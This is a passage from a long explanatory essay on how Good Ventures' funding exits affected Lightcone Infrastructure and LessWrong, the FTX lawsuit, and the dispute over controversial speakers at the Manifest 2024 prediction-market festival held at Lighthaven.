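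Moskovitz took part of this as an accusation of lying. After Moskovitz explained why he needed to speak in general terms, Habryka said he would not call the statement a lie, but still thought it should have conveyed how much the policy resembled a blacklist. This criticism seems fair, because someone who read only the statement would expect an organisation with one project in an area Good Ventures had left and three in areas it still funded to lose funding only for the first.

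Moskovitz declined to explain individual decisions because, in his experience, any further detail gave people more to attack. He had in mind effective altruists rather than journalists, and said they wanted to debate the exact borders of each closed area in the comments and in private messages. He summed up their attitude as "give an inch, fight a mile", and said he would therefore "choose to be less legible instead".

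This spared him some arguments, but it left grantees to guess which areas were excluded, and cautious grantees will avoid even work that might have been acceptable. The LessWrong commenter who described the blacklist had heard from several organisations that Open Philanthropy had strongly hinted they might lose everything if they even started work in certain areas. When Habryka told Moskovitz that Open Philanthropy's own staff had grown more guarded, Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had had a chilling effect. He wrote that he had not intended it and would try to reduce it.

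### October 2025 and after

On 1 October 2025 Berger added an update under his original post, saying that Good Ventures was now open to supporting whatever Open Philanthropy recommended on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of AI policy work on the political right and "a couple other smaller areas". Berger gave the example of macrostrategy, the study of the largest questions about humanity's long-run future. For now, Good Ventures would judge everything except digital minds case by case, and Berger hoped to work out clearer limits later.

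He gave no reason for the change, so it is weak evidence for any one account of the original decision. The couple might have gained conviction or time, or come to see the risks differently. Moskovitz had written in 2024 that AI safety deserved more of his limited energy "in this period", and that he hoped this would not always be so. The update does show that the objection to digital minds was not permanent. Berger did not mention invertebrates, wild animals or the rationality community.

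Berger did not consider the update a huge change in practice, because Open Philanthropy was increasingly able to take promising work to other donors. That March, he had written that the spread of grants across causes reflected the leadership's unconstrained recommendations less than it used to. Donors had different preferences, he wrote, and he would be doing them a disservice by treating their money as interchangeable. At that time, the public grants database generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures, so outsiders could not easily tell whether another donor had picked up an area that Good Ventures had dropped.

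Funding from donors other than Good Ventures has grown since then, to over $200 million in 2025 at Coefficient Giving alone. In her talk at Stanford PACS, Tuna said she had always hoped the organisation would serve other donors too. Digital minds researchers can also apply to Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and runs a fund for the field. *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* announced grants and fellowships. But a refusal by Good Ventures matters less only if another donor wants to fund the work. Money given to fight lead poisoning, for example, does not help a researcher who studies shrimp.

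More donors can also mean more reputations to protect. In the letter Coefficient Giving published in March 2026, Berger wrote that he expected working with more donors to create a "natural and somewhat appropriate temptation" towards caution, but that he wanted to keep making occasional bets that seem weird. He also wrote that Good Ventures was eager to give faster.

Ben Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, asked Berger that September whether he minded that traditional philanthropists found some of this work strange. Berger said weirdness was a drawback, but he thought philanthropy was the right home for causes that had a strong ethical argument but were unlikely to win over a majority of voters or make a profit. He also said the effective altruist label had "a lot of baggage", although Coefficient still paid for much of the movement's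 infrastructure. Smith mentioned shrimp welfare among the things Coefficient supports, and Berger did not correct him. Neither said whose money paid for it, so the exchange is not evidence that Good Ventures has resumed funding work on invertebrates.

Moskovitz has begun to give through channels where other people also choose the grants. He put money into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, and he is on the tentative list of funders for a new platform that Habryka announced that summer in *Lightcone Commons* (2026). Habryka expected him to give about $5 million in the first round, and $10 million over the first year if that round went well.

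Each funder on the platform decides how to spend its own money, either by choosing projects directly or by following evaluators it trusts. Funders who want the same project split the cost, and none can block another's grant. Moskovitz can therefore fund only work he is willing to stand behind and leave the rest to others, which is close to the division of responsibility he asked for in 2024. Critics could still link him to other participants' grants, and his experience with Chesa Boudin had shown him how little a correction helps. He would be taking that risk on a platform run by Habryka, whose organisation lost its largest funder when Good Ventures stopped funding the rationality community.

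## Lightcone and LessWrong lose their largest funder

Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that Habryka runs, had a core team of seven in late 2024. The team has run LessWrong since 2017. It also runs the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people intend, and helped build the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantmaking process. Its most expensive project is Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley, California. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal from late 2024, Habryka put the cost at $16.5 million for a former hotel and about $6 million for the renovation, a total close to what Open Philanthropy committed to Wytham Abbey.

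### How the grants ended

Open Philanthropy supported Lightcone in September 2022, apparently with $4.5 million. In 2023 it recommended two more grants, worth $2.96 million over two years. According to Open Philanthropy, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and the other $370,000 was an exit grant for the rest of Lightcone's work. An exit grant is a last payment that gives a grantee time to find other money. Open Philanthropy had therefore started to withdraw the year before Good Ventures announced its own exits. It gave no reason in its description of the grants.

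One project that suffered was Lightspeed Grants, which Habryka had designed so that donors other than Tallinn could give money away without building their own foundations. He had asked Open Philanthropy to pay for its development and running costs, not for the grants. Commenting on Open Philanthropy's June 2024 announcement, he wrote that he had stopped working on Lightspeed largely because Open Philanthropy had cut its funding for everything at Lightcone except LessWrong. He also said that Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged him from such projects for years.

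A commenter thought it natural for Tallinn to pay for a system that mainly helped him give, and said that if Open Philanthropy paid, the field would still depend on Open Philanthropy. Habryka conceded that the decision was "not a crazy" one. Moskovitz replied that he too wanted more funders, regretted the lost time and energy, and accepted much of the responsibility.

LessWrong's own funding ended differently. In his 2024 appeal, Habryka wrote that Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund Lightcone. By his account, Open Philanthropy could not use the foundation's money for a project that did almost any "rationality community building", even if this was a small part of its work and the reason to fund it was something else. He found the exact limits confusing and thought people were still working them out, but Lightcone was clearly excluded. He added that, as far as he knew,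 most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong was well worth funding.

Eli Rose, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had worked on several of the grants to Lightcone, confirmed part of this in a comment on the appeal. He explained that Good Ventures had left the area before Open Philanthropy decided whether to renew its support, or at what level, and he was not sure what the decision would have been. Rose thought LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had been strongly positive for the field and would probably remain so for some years. He also thought many readers who shared Lightcone's goals could reasonably count it among their best options for a donation, though he had no strong view of its other projects.

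Rose's comment is good evidence that Good Ventures dropped LessWrong for some reason other than a judgment by Open Philanthropy's staff that it had failed. The comment doesn't show that the staff would have renewed the grant in full, and they had already ended their support for Lightcone's other work.

### What Open Philanthropy's surveys found

Habryka's best evidence for LessWrong came from two surveys by Open Philanthropy, which could no longer fund it. Open Philanthropy surveyed people it thought were doing promising work on catastrophic risks, about 200 in 2020 and 350 in 2023, and asked what had drawn them into the field or made them more effective. The 2020 survey is apparently the one Zabel's team relied on when it judged that in-person events mattered enough to justify a permanent venue.

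In 2020 the staff turned the answers into points, gave more weight to the people whose work they expected to matter most, and compared each programme's points with its spending. A point cost $9 at SPARC, a summer programme run mostly by volunteers, and $46 at LessWrong. It cost $88 at 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, and $223 at the Centre for Effective Altruism, including its forum. The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills at workshops, came last at $273. SPARC's figure excludes the value of its volunteers' time. Open Philanthropy chose the programmes partly because their budgets were easy to find, and Lightcone removed one organisation that had ranked below LessWrong, at that organisation's request.

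For 2023, Open Philanthropy gave Lightcone only the number of respondents who placed each item among their top four influences, rounded to the nearest five. Habryka divided these numbers by his own estimates of what each programme spent between 2020 and early 2023.

| Programme | Mentions | Assumed annual budget | Mentions per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone, including LessWrong | 55 | $2.3 million | 6.8 |
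| 80,000 Hours | 125 | $6 million | 6.4 |
| University groups | 90 | $5 million | 5.0 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 70 | $6 million | 3.6 |

Habryka called this "definitely an abuse of numbers". He concluded only that Lightcone was competitive with the best programmes, and admitted that the case for ranking it first was unstable. Rounding alone could reverse the order at the top. Lightcone's 55 mentions are the sum of two rounded figures, 40 for LessWrong and 15 for everything else, so the true total could be about 50 to 60, or 6.2 to 7.4 mentions per million dollars.

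He left out the 45 mentions of writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, because he did not know what cost to compare them with. Some people who named LessWrong may also have been thinking of essays they read before Lightcone ran the site, so Lightcone's later spending cannot have paid for those essays.

Rose raised the more serious difficulty that a donor needs to know what the next dollar would achieve, not what the average dollar achieved in the past. Users write most of LessWrong's content, and many would presumably keep writing if the site had a smaller staff. Rose guessed that returns diminish perhaps three to ten times more steeply at LessWrong than at many other grantees, and called this "a very made-up number". Suppose it means that the next dollar, relative to the average dollar, achieves a third to a tenth as much at LessWrong as at those grantees. The $46 from 2020 then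 becomes equivalent to $138 to $460, and LessWrong falls behind 80,000 Hours.

Habryka disagreed that LessWrong could keep going with little new development. The old version of the site had been run that way, with moderators and working servers, and he recalled that it declined surprisingly fast, partly because it was slow to adapt to mobile phones. He expected the current site to gradually die within three or four years if his team developed it much more slowly. This is a plausible reason to keep paying some developers, but it doesn't show how many are needed.

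A donor can learn little about Lighthaven from either survey, because Habryka's spending estimate excludes its construction and the period covered ended before the venue could have had much effect. The surveys also could not count people who were put off by the rationality community and went to work on something else. Open Philanthropy did ask about harmful influences, but Rose doubted that it had captured them well, since things had mostly gone right for its respondents.

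Not all of Open Philanthropy's staff valued public writing as highly as Habryka did. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, a staff member who posts on the forum as lukeprog, credited most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to dozens of people who had worked for years mostly behind the scenes. He had in mind government AI safety institutes, export controls on chips and some technical research. He considered public argument a small, though possibly necessary, part of the work, and noted that essays on AI risk had influenced many of these people years earlier. His view is compatible with the survey results, since a site can bring many people into a field even if most of the later progress happens elsewhere.

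### Passing on only what is obviously safe

In April 2025, Habryka gave a broader explanation of what had gone wrong in the podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*. He believed Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation between mid-2023 and early 2024. After that, in his account, a good project had to be obviously unlikely to cause embarrassment, not just unlikely to, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

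Suppose a donor would accept any project with less than a 5% chance of a damaging scandal. A programme officer who has spent weeks with a group puts the chance at 2%, but someone who reads a one-paragraph summary would guess 10%. The officer could explain why the lower figure is right in an hour with the donor, but not in five minutes, and a failed attempt may make him warier of her next proposal. She therefore drops a project that he would have accepted if he had known what she knew. Over many grants, the staff end up choosing projects by how safe they look at a glance.

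This criticism is stronger than a complaint that the donor is timid, because a timid donor still makes the grants it wants. If Habryka is right, Good Ventures was losing projects that met its own standard, and these losses would not show up in its very low rate of refusals.

Some evidence supports him. Open Philanthropy had announced a higher bar for any grant that might take up the foundation's limited attention, and a project that needs a long explanation takes up a lot of it. Moskovitz had also accepted that his decisions made staff more guarded.

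A shortage of contact is a poor explanation for Lightcone's loss of funding. Moskovitz discussed Lightcone and its community directly and at length with Habryka, and still did not want to fund it. He had also lost confidence that anyone, including himself, could spot the troublesome grants in advance. So even if the officer in the example had been given her hour, he might still have doubted her 2% estimate. The shortage of contact probably did more damage to small projects that Moskovitz had never heard of.

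The podcast's hosts linked to Open Philanthropy's written response and read it aloud at the end of the episode. Berger had publicly answered Habryka a year earlier on the central question of how tightly the donor constrained the staff. He pointed out that programme staff had always had to put their grants through a wider review. He said that he and the staff would now face "somewhat more constraints", and he thought that colleagues would differ over how much of a drawback these were.

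Habryka offered to bet that a survey of the staff would show they expected to lose a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants. Berger said he certainly agreed with "non-trivial", but that whether the change was "huge", as Habryka had called it, was a matter of judgement. Moskovitz said that the constraint was inseparable from the lack of other donors, and that Berger's team was already talking to potential donors. Habryka doubted that new donors could undo the change. He also suspected that staff would continue to protect Moskovitz's reputation when they advised other people, because outsiders would still associate Open Philanthropy with its main donor.

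In his answer, Berger conceded that the policy would stop some of the organisation's most valuable grants, and disputed only the scale. He did not address whether staff would also hold back projects that Good Ventures would have accepted, which is the part of Habryka's argument that is hardest to check from outside. Muehlhauser, however, complained of a growing number of misconceptions among rationalists and effective altruists about what Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risk team funded and why.

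Listeners also disputed the podcast's account of Moskovitz's motives. In the comments on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, one objected that Moskovitz had repeatedly rejected the idea that he was simply protecting his reputation. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had been frustrated by particular misreadings but had confirmed the general outline.

Habryka is not a neutral source, since his organisation had lost its funding and he had told Moskovitz in 2024 that he thought the combined grants of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were bad for the world. In the podcast comments, he said he still believed this of Open Philanthropy, though with much less confidence, even after allowing for the limits that Good Ventures imposed. He guessed that Open Philanthropy would have done good overall if Karnofsky had stayed in charge.

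### The dispute over decoupling

Rationalists try to judge a claim separately from its author's other opinions and associates, which they call decoupling. This lets a reader learn from a good essay on AI by someone with repugnant views on another subject. Many people outside the community do the same without having a name for it. Moskovitz said he agreed with the spirit of following arguments wherever they lead, but not with how the rationality community practised it.

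Moskovitz thought decoupling had become "a kind of purity test", and that the community welcomed people with the most fringe opinions as long as they held at least one view that was both true and contrarian. If the community wanted to operate freely, he thought, it should find funders who sincerely believed in that approach. In another comment, he said that rationalists actively made room for people with fringe opinions, even in spaces where they were only guests. He could not set the wider movement's norms, he said, but he could control "whether I fuel it".

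Habryka agreed that rationalists decouple heavily, but said that refusing to dismiss people on one subject because of their views on another was different from inviting them "into the fold". He said the community was extremely selective about whom it gave lasting respect. Another commenter thought LessWrong and the effective altruism forum contained about the same amount of deliberate provocation, and that neither had much.

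Habryka and Moskovitz were partly talking about different things, Habryka about whose arguments the community takes seriously over many years and Moskovitz about who turns up and gets an audience. A community can be strict about whose arguments it takes seriously but relaxed about who gets an audience, and a funder who sees his money pay for that audience will care mostly about who gets it. Moskovitz also had recent events in mind, including the speakers at the Manifest conference.

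Habryka proposed ignoring the community's social norms and judging Lightcone by its effect on AI risk. Donors could let grantees choose their methods, as he thought effective altruist philanthropy and Silicon Valley had often done with great success. He considered it extreme to exclude everything associated with a community, and argued that if Moskovitz was right about its faults, they would result in a lack of impact.

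That last step is weak, because the available measures of impact mostly count benefits. Suppose LessWrong brings 40 good researchers into AI safety, and its reputation for tolerating ugly opinions drives away 15 others. A survey of people in the field would include the 40 but not the 15. The site would still have done more good than harm, but less good overall than the survey suggested, and a donor could reasonably ask whether different norms might have kept both groups. Habryka himself guessed in his 2024 appeal that the negative effects of Lightcone's wider social circle were about as large as the positive ones, and he credited Lightcone with reducing the negative effects.

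Stricter norms also have a downside that is just as hard to measure. People who worry that one unpopular opinion will exclude them may stop volunteering unusual ideas, including the ones a field needs. Lightcone Infrastructure claims that LessWrong's readers took deep learning, the replication crisis in science and the COVID pandemic seriously before most others did. This list is not strong evidence, since it was chosen afterwards and leaves out whatever the same readers took seriously that came to nothing. Still, on AI, the subject that matters most here, they recognized early and correctly that the technology would be enormously important.

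The total would not have settled the matter for Moskovitz, who did not want to be responsible for the community at all. Habryka thought Moskovitz was taking on a burden that nobody required of him. He argued that people tolerate billionaires who spend fortunes on yachts without justifying each purchase, so they could surely tolerate one who did not defend every grant. But Moskovitz had already found in San Francisco that people take a grant as an endorsement of someone's opinions, which they do not usually do with a yacht.

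A forum user who admitted to knowing little of the background later suggested that people often cite reputation when their real objection is moral. Someone who finds a view racist may say instead that it will alienate people, to avoid a long online argument about what counts as racism. A rationalist can then reply that truth matters more than image, and the two never discuss their real disagreement. The comment is weak evidence about Moskovitz's own motives, but it helps explain why he and Habryka spent so much of their exchange on whether the subject was reputation at all.

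### Do unusual ideas attract donors?

Habryka believed that unusual work had helped to draw in Tallinn, Buterin and McCaleb. His examples included LessWrong itself and research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two early centres of thought about advanced AI. They also included studies of insect suffering, uploading minds to computers and how a civilisation might spread through space. Open Philanthropy had funded some of this work, and he expected that without such work fewer of the world's most ethical and intelligent people would want to be involved.

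Moskovitz asked whether Habryka really thought Good Ventures' earlier grants had caused these donors to give. He also said that Habryka could treat the episode as evidence of how the community's ideas and conduct looked to people whose support he wanted, but had instead decided that those people were wrong. Habryka agreed that he should change his mind somewhat, and said that failing to persuade someone as thoughtful as Moskovitz was evidence he cared about.

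Gifts to Lightcone give some support to Habryka's argument. Buterin and McCaleb each gave Lightcone $1 million in 2023, and Tallinn's fund has continued to back it, so some rich donors evidently like this kind of work. But the gifts don't show that the unusual ideas brought these donors to AI safety, or that they would have given less to the field if Good Ventures had never funded such ideas.

The comparison also leaves out donors who stayed away, because nobody can list them. Moskovitz is an exception, and Good Ventures gives far more each year than the other three donors have given to Lightcone. Losing one donor of that size could outweigh attracting several others. However, a single foundation doesn't have to please both kinds of donor. If Good Ventures funds conventional work and other donors have enough money to fund the rest, the field can keep both.

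### Two lost funders and a lawsuit

In 2022 Lightcone's three large funders were Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Habryka reported that by late 2024 its annual spending had fallen from about $8 million to about $3 million. He said most of these changes began in 2023, so Good Ventures' decision, announced in June 2024, cannot explain most of the fall. The 2023 grant for LessWrong was also due to run for two years.

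When FTX collapsed, Lightcone lost a future donor, and the bankrupt company's estate sued to recover the money FTX had given. Habryka spent most of his energy for a year on the defence. Lightcone paid back $1.7 million, about half of what it had received, and spent roughly another 15% on lawyers. FTX never gave money directly for Lighthaven, but its staff had encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively, so Lightcone was also left with a large property and a mortgage that cost $1 million a year in interest.

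Tallinn and the parent organisation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund provided the $1.7 million, partly as an advance on later donations. Tallinn expects to pay only half of what the fund recommends for Lightcone until he has withheld a total of $1.29 million. Lightcone would receive $500,000 from a $1 million recommendation, and the fund would have to recommend $2.58 million in total before Lightcone received the full amount again.

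Habryka estimated "extremely roughly" that Lightcone had $1 left out of every $6 it had received in 2022. He counted $4 as lost because two of its three funders had gone, and another $1 as going towards work originally done under an FTX grant. If the three funders were about equal in size, FTX accounts for $3 of the $5 lost and Open Philanthropy for $2. The $1 deducted from Tallinn's money is a temporary loss, but Good Ventures has given no sign that it will return.

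Another way to estimate the cost of Good Ventures' exit is to assume that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have renewed the LessWrong grant at the same level. That would have been worth about $1.3 million a year, nearly two-thirds of the $2 million that Lightcone needed in donations for 2026. Rose was unsure what Open Philanthropy would have decided, so this figure is closer to an upper limit than a central guess, at least for LessWrong.

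Other institutions could not easily fill the gap. About half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders usually had to abstain from judging Lightcone because they were friends with its staff. Habryka had never applied to the Long-Term Future Fund because he was a manager there. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a podcast conversation with Austin Chen, he called the Survival and Flourishing Fund risk averse and opinionated about which grants it allowed, and said he wanted a system that required less trust.

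In late 2024, with about $200,000 in the bank, Lightcone asked its readers for $3 million, including $2 million for mortgage interest, part of which was a payment it had postponed. The appeal succeeded, and in 2025 donations almost exactly covered the $3.1 million gap between its spending and its earnings, with help from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a fund for effective altruist infrastructure. Unlike Wytham Abbey, Lighthaven came close to paying for itself, earning $3.2 million against costs of $3.6 million.

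Lightcone needed about $2 million for 2026, and Habryka expected to shut it down and sell Lighthaven if he could not raise at least $1.4 million. By June, donors had given $1,457,155 through Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match 12.5% of donations, or about $180,000 on that sum. The rate would have been 25% without the repayments to Tallinn. Lightcone also takes gifts by other routes, so it had probably raised enough to survive, but not much more.

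Individual donors have made Lightcone less dependent on any one person's reputation, but they also care about whom it deals with. One former donor published a case against giving to Lightcone, partly because Lighthaven had hosted an event where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke. According to this donor, Habryka had said that the venue would also rent space, perhaps at a higher price, to AI companies recruiting people to make their systems more powerful. Some of the donor's friends had given money to keep Lighthaven open as a place for reducing the dangers of AI, and they regretted it when they heard this.

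## Manifest: paying for a platform

A much louder dispute about Lighthaven's customers concerned Manifest, a yearly festival about prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Manifold, which runs such a market, held the first Manifest in Berkeley in September 2023. For the second, in June 2024, it rented Lighthaven and organised the festival with Manifund, the nonprofit that publishes the bulletin of AI safety funders. The organisers hoped for 500 to 700 people, according to *Come to Manifest 2024* (2024). Austin Chen, who co-founded Manifold and started Manifund, ran the festival with two colleagues and invited about 40 of its roughly 60 special guests.

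The objections were mainly to about seven of the 57 speakers listed on the website. The speakers also included the election forecaster Nate Silver and Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, and session topics included AI and Aristotle.

### The disputed guests

In August 2023 HuffPost reported that the right-wing writer Richard Hanania had published white-nationalist commentary under a pseudonym in the early 2010s. Hanania has since apologised for it. Chen knew about the controversy when he invited Hanania to the first Manifest, and another speaker withdrew in protest.

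Chen defended the invitation in Manifold's *In response to a Manifest conference speaker withdrawing* (2023), a letter to that speaker. One reason was that Hanania had championed prediction markets and run a forecasting tournament with Manifold. Another was that Hanania had renounced his old views, and Chen believed in second chances. Chen also wanted Manifold to be a neutral provider of infrastructure, where people who disagree can bet against each other, and he thought its conference should follow the same principle. According to a forum commenter, the organisers first listed Hanania as a speaker, but he eventually came as a "special guest".

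Hanania was on the list again in 2024. Chen also invited Jonathan Anomaly, an academic who had written a paper called *Defending Eugenics*; Brian Chau, who campaigns for faster AI development; and Simone and Malcolm Collins, who want people to have more children. Chen's co-founder Stephen Grugett invited the physicist Steve Hsu and Razib Khan, who writes about genetics.

Chen gave his reasons in *Why so many "racists" at Manifest?* (2024). He had heard Anomaly give an impressive talk on screening embryos, and he wanted Chau to debate Holly Elmore, who runs a group that campaigns to pause AI development. In general, he looked for notable people who had something interesting to say and whom attendees would enjoy hearing. His own taste also mattered a lot. Manifold's account of how the first festival came together, *The recipe for a festival with a median score of 10/10*, includes the advice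 "Make a festival for Austin", meaning Chen.

Many critics worried about "human biodiversity", a label for claims that races differ genetically in intelligence and other traits. They call it scientific racism. Chen later said he knew almost nothing about the subject and, as far as he knew, had invited nobody to speak about it. He was open to the criticism that he should have looked harder at his guests' beliefs, though he had many other things to do.

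### The Guardian's article

Soon after the 2024 festival, The Guardian ran an article by Jason Wilson and Ali Winston headlined "Sam Bankman-Fried Funded a Group with Racist Ties. FTX Wants its $5m Back". *In Defence of Manifest 2024* (2024), an attendee's angry rebuttal in Quillette, lists the article's main claims. Wilson and Winston alleged that Lightcone had bought Lighthaven with FTX's money, and that conferences there had given a platform to racists, misogynists and eugenicists. They called Anomaly a eugenicist and the economist Robin Hanson misogynistic, and they cited a letter that Khan had once written to a white-nationalist website.

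Some of this was wrong. Habryka replied that no FTX money had gone into buying Lighthaven, and that the company that owned it belonged to the Center for Applied Rationality, not Lightcone. Wilson and Winston had also mistaken Manifund for a prediction market. Quillette complained that The Guardian took nearly two days to make the corrections. It also objected that "eugenicist" was a misleading word for Anomaly, who uses "eugenics" to cover voluntary choices such as screening embryos.

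The errors about money don't affect the complaint about the guests. In *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024* (2024), a pseudonymous attendee called the article flawed but agreed that the event had "platformed a lot of problematic people". The attendee counted eight special guests whose views fell under eugenics or human biodiversity at Manifest and LessOnline, a writers' festival held at Lighthaven the weekend before.

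### What attendees reported

The same attendee had mostly enjoyed the festival and found people extremely friendly, but said the disputed guests had drawn a crowd that came for those subjects and made coded remarks to strangers to see whether they were sympathetic. The attendee gave few specific examples, for fear of being recognised. A member of the Lighthaven team objected that the attendee had called people racist without showing what they had said, and had failed to separate a grave accusation from a description of someone's beliefs about genetics. The team member would accept only that Manifest had "invited some controversial speakers", and admitted that some of them, including Hanania the year before, seemed edgy for its own sake.

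A Black attendee commented on Chen's post that they had almost stayed away because of Hanania. At the festival they walked past a conversation in which someone asked Hanania why minorities do so badly in many fields, "which did not feel great". The attendee found many of the provocative guests very kind and felt fine afterwards. But they thought many reasonable people would not feel fine, and asked others not to treat those people's discomfort as a lack of curiosity. Another commenter argued that Hanania deserved his place because he tells a mostly right-wing audience where its beliefs are wrong.

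Attendees rated Manifest 9.0 out of 10 on average when the organisers asked whether they would recommend it to a friend. That average excludes people who stayed away. One professional forecaster, who runs an AI think tank, wrote that the festival would normally be an obvious event to attend but that its guests made it unappealing.

A couple of months before the festival, Chen and his colleagues had already worried about "evaporative cooling", in which provocative guests put off reasonable people and the remaining crowd becomes more extreme. His remedy was to invite more guests who were "warm, kind and gracious", and he later thought he could have done more of this. But as the forecaster's comment shows, people who dislike the disputed guests may not want to spend a weekend balancing them out.

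Some of the reputational damage extended to other forecasters. Someone who introduces newcomers to effective altruism in New York wrote that the episode would make them more reluctant to recommend Manifold or forecasting groups close to the movement, especially to people from under-represented groups. Chen asked people not to judge forecasting as a whole by his choices.

### Who paid for Manifest

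Chen has said that ticket sales and corporate sponsors paid for Manifest, and that Manifold, Manifund and Manifest never received Open Philanthropy funding. In the forum discussion of Good Ventures' exits, a commenter told Moskovitz that it was unfair to blame rationalists for Hanania's presence at Manifest, and mistakenly suggested that most of the money had come from Open Philanthropy.

Chen was in a position to know, and the commenter offered no source. Manifold also publishes its finances, and one critic used them to show that it depended on effective altruist money. The argument that followed was about grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and FTX's Future Fund, and nobody pointed to one from Open Philanthropy.

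The critic had a point about Manifold itself. By Chen's figures, the company had raised about $2.9 million in investment, including $1 million from the Future Fund, and $1.5 million in grants. Effective altruist money makes up about 57% of the total if it includes the Future Fund's investment and all the grants, or about 34% if it includes only the grants. But this money went to the company, which later put on a festival that covered its own costs.

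Chen has also guessed at why Open Philanthropy never funded his projects. He thinks they were at first too hard for it to understand. He speculates that by the time Open Philanthropy had a full-time grantmaker for forecasting, it saw them as too great a reputational risk, partly because of the speakers at Manifest. This is plausible, but Open Philanthropy has not publicly given this reason and may have had others.

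### From one speaker to a whole movement

Open Philanthropy was connected to Manifest because it had funded Lightcone, which ran the venue. The Guardian's headline made a similar connection for Bankman-Fried. In such cases, a man with an ugly record attends a festival at a venue run by an organisation that a donor once supported. Because the donor is a well-known effective altruist, the man's record reflects on thousands of people who had never heard of him.

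Links like these can connect a funder to almost anyone. Quillette noted that the claims about Chau came from an article by a journalist-in-residence at Tarbell, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy also funds. Open Philanthropy's money could therefore be traced both to the operator of the venue where Chau was due to speak and to the organisation that hosted one of his critics. It would be silly to conclude that Open Philanthropy endorsed both of them.

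A more useful test is what each party knew and could have changed. Chen and Grugett chose the guests, knew after 2023 that some choices would upset people, and could have chosen differently, so they are answerable for the list. Chen accepted this when he told critics to get angry with him and not with his colleagues or Lighthaven. He was less convincing when he described Manifest as something like "a scaled up house party". One commenter replied that the organisers of a leading conference help to shape a young field, whatever they intend. Another thought the comparison made things worse, since people will put up with an unpleasant expert at a conference but have no reason to at a party.

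The member of the Lighthaven team argued that the venue had only rented space to a paying customer and left it free to choose its speakers. That defence is weaker for Lighthaven than for a hotel, which nobody expects to vet the speeches in its ballroom, because Lighthaven is closer to its customers. Its staff knew what sort of guests Manifest attracted, and by 2026 visitors could buy a joint ticket to Manifest and the other gatherings held there over the same ten days. Lightcone therefore bears some responsibility for continuing to host the festival, though much less than the people who sent the invitations.

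The venue's donors are another step removed from the festival, and hosting it can reduce the amount they have to give, contrary to what people tend to assume. Suppose a festival pays $150,000 for a weekend that costs a donor-funded venue $100,000 to host. The donors then have to give $50,000 less than they otherwise would, so they are not paying for the festival in any ordinary sense. But the venue might not exist without them, and a donor who dislikes how people use it can attach conditions or stop giving.

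A funder is reasonably answerable for what it knowingly pays for, and for a pattern it knows about and continues to support. If Open Philanthropy had sponsored Manifest in 2024, after the argument about Hanania the year before, it would have had to answer for the guest list. As a funder of Lightcone, it did not owe anyone an explanation for each speaker, but it could fairly face questions about whether to keep supporting an organisation that rents to such events. It had already decided in 2023 to end its support for Lightcone's work outside LessWrong.

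Effective altruists as a group had made none of the decisions about Manifest, but many felt that the festival affected them. *Responses to Manifest are not about Manifest* argued that critics cared less about one invitation than about a wider trend, and that they worried about whether minorities would feel unwelcome and whether an identity the critics valued would become associated with racists. A commenter, borrowing the legal idea of jurisdiction, thought effective altruists were entitled to object. The organisers had promoted Manifest on the movement's forum, and in 2023 *Forecasting Festival hosted by Manifold* had invited everyone in the effective altruist and LessWrong communities. Even without these links, the commenter argued, people whose reputation suffers are entitled to say publicly that they disagree, whether or not outsiders were reasonable to connect them with the event.

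Others worried that some of the criticism amounted to telling the organisers whom they could talk to. But people can complain, stay away or refuse to pay without taking away an organiser's freedom to invite anyone.

### Moskovitz and Habryka on platforms

Moskovitz was discussing with Habryka whether new donors could make Open Philanthropy more independent of him. He wrote that he no longer wanted to wake up to find somebody he loathed "getting platformed only to discover I paid for the platform".

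Moskovitz did not name the person or the platform. Manifest had come up elsewhere in the discussion, in the comment about Hanania, but he may have been thinking of something else. If he did mean Manifest, he was counting indirect funding, because Open Philanthropy had made no grant to the festival or its organisers.

Habryka replied that a platform that works properly will almost always host people its builders strongly disagree with or find despicable. He had found many people on LessWrong despicable himself, but he saw his job as letting readers form their own opinions of them, not imposing his. He also argued that donors are responsible for the consequences of withholding money. In his view, a donor who spends millions on enlarging effective altruism and AI safety but neglects the places where their members argue and learn from one another shares the blame when those communities go wrong.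 He compared such a donor to a manager who hires too many people and takes no interest in the company's culture.

This argument is strong for LessWrong, where anyone can write and the staff cannot approve of every author. It is weaker for Manifest's featured guests, whom Chen and Grugett chose individually. Chen wrote in his 2023 letter that running a conference differs from hosting an online platform, although he was thinking mainly of physical safety. Lighthaven falls between the two, because its staff choose their customers but not their customers' guests.

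Habryka's explanation of why a good platform will host some loathsome people gives donors a reason not to blame those who run it, but it doesn't oblige Moskovitz or any other particular donor to fund one. Habryka's point about neglect is harder for Moskovitz to dismiss, because the field has so few large donors that a platform may close if he stops funding it.

### Later festivals

By 2025 Chen was an adviser to the festival and David Chee was its head organiser. Manifold and Manifund's *Manifest 2025* listed guests such as Silver, Carlsmith and the economics writer Noah Smith at the top, and named the prediction market Polymarket as the main sponsor. Hanania and Hsu appeared further down among people with "good odds" of coming, which doesn't prove that they came. The site also showed odds for its 16 headline guests, two of whom were at 0%.

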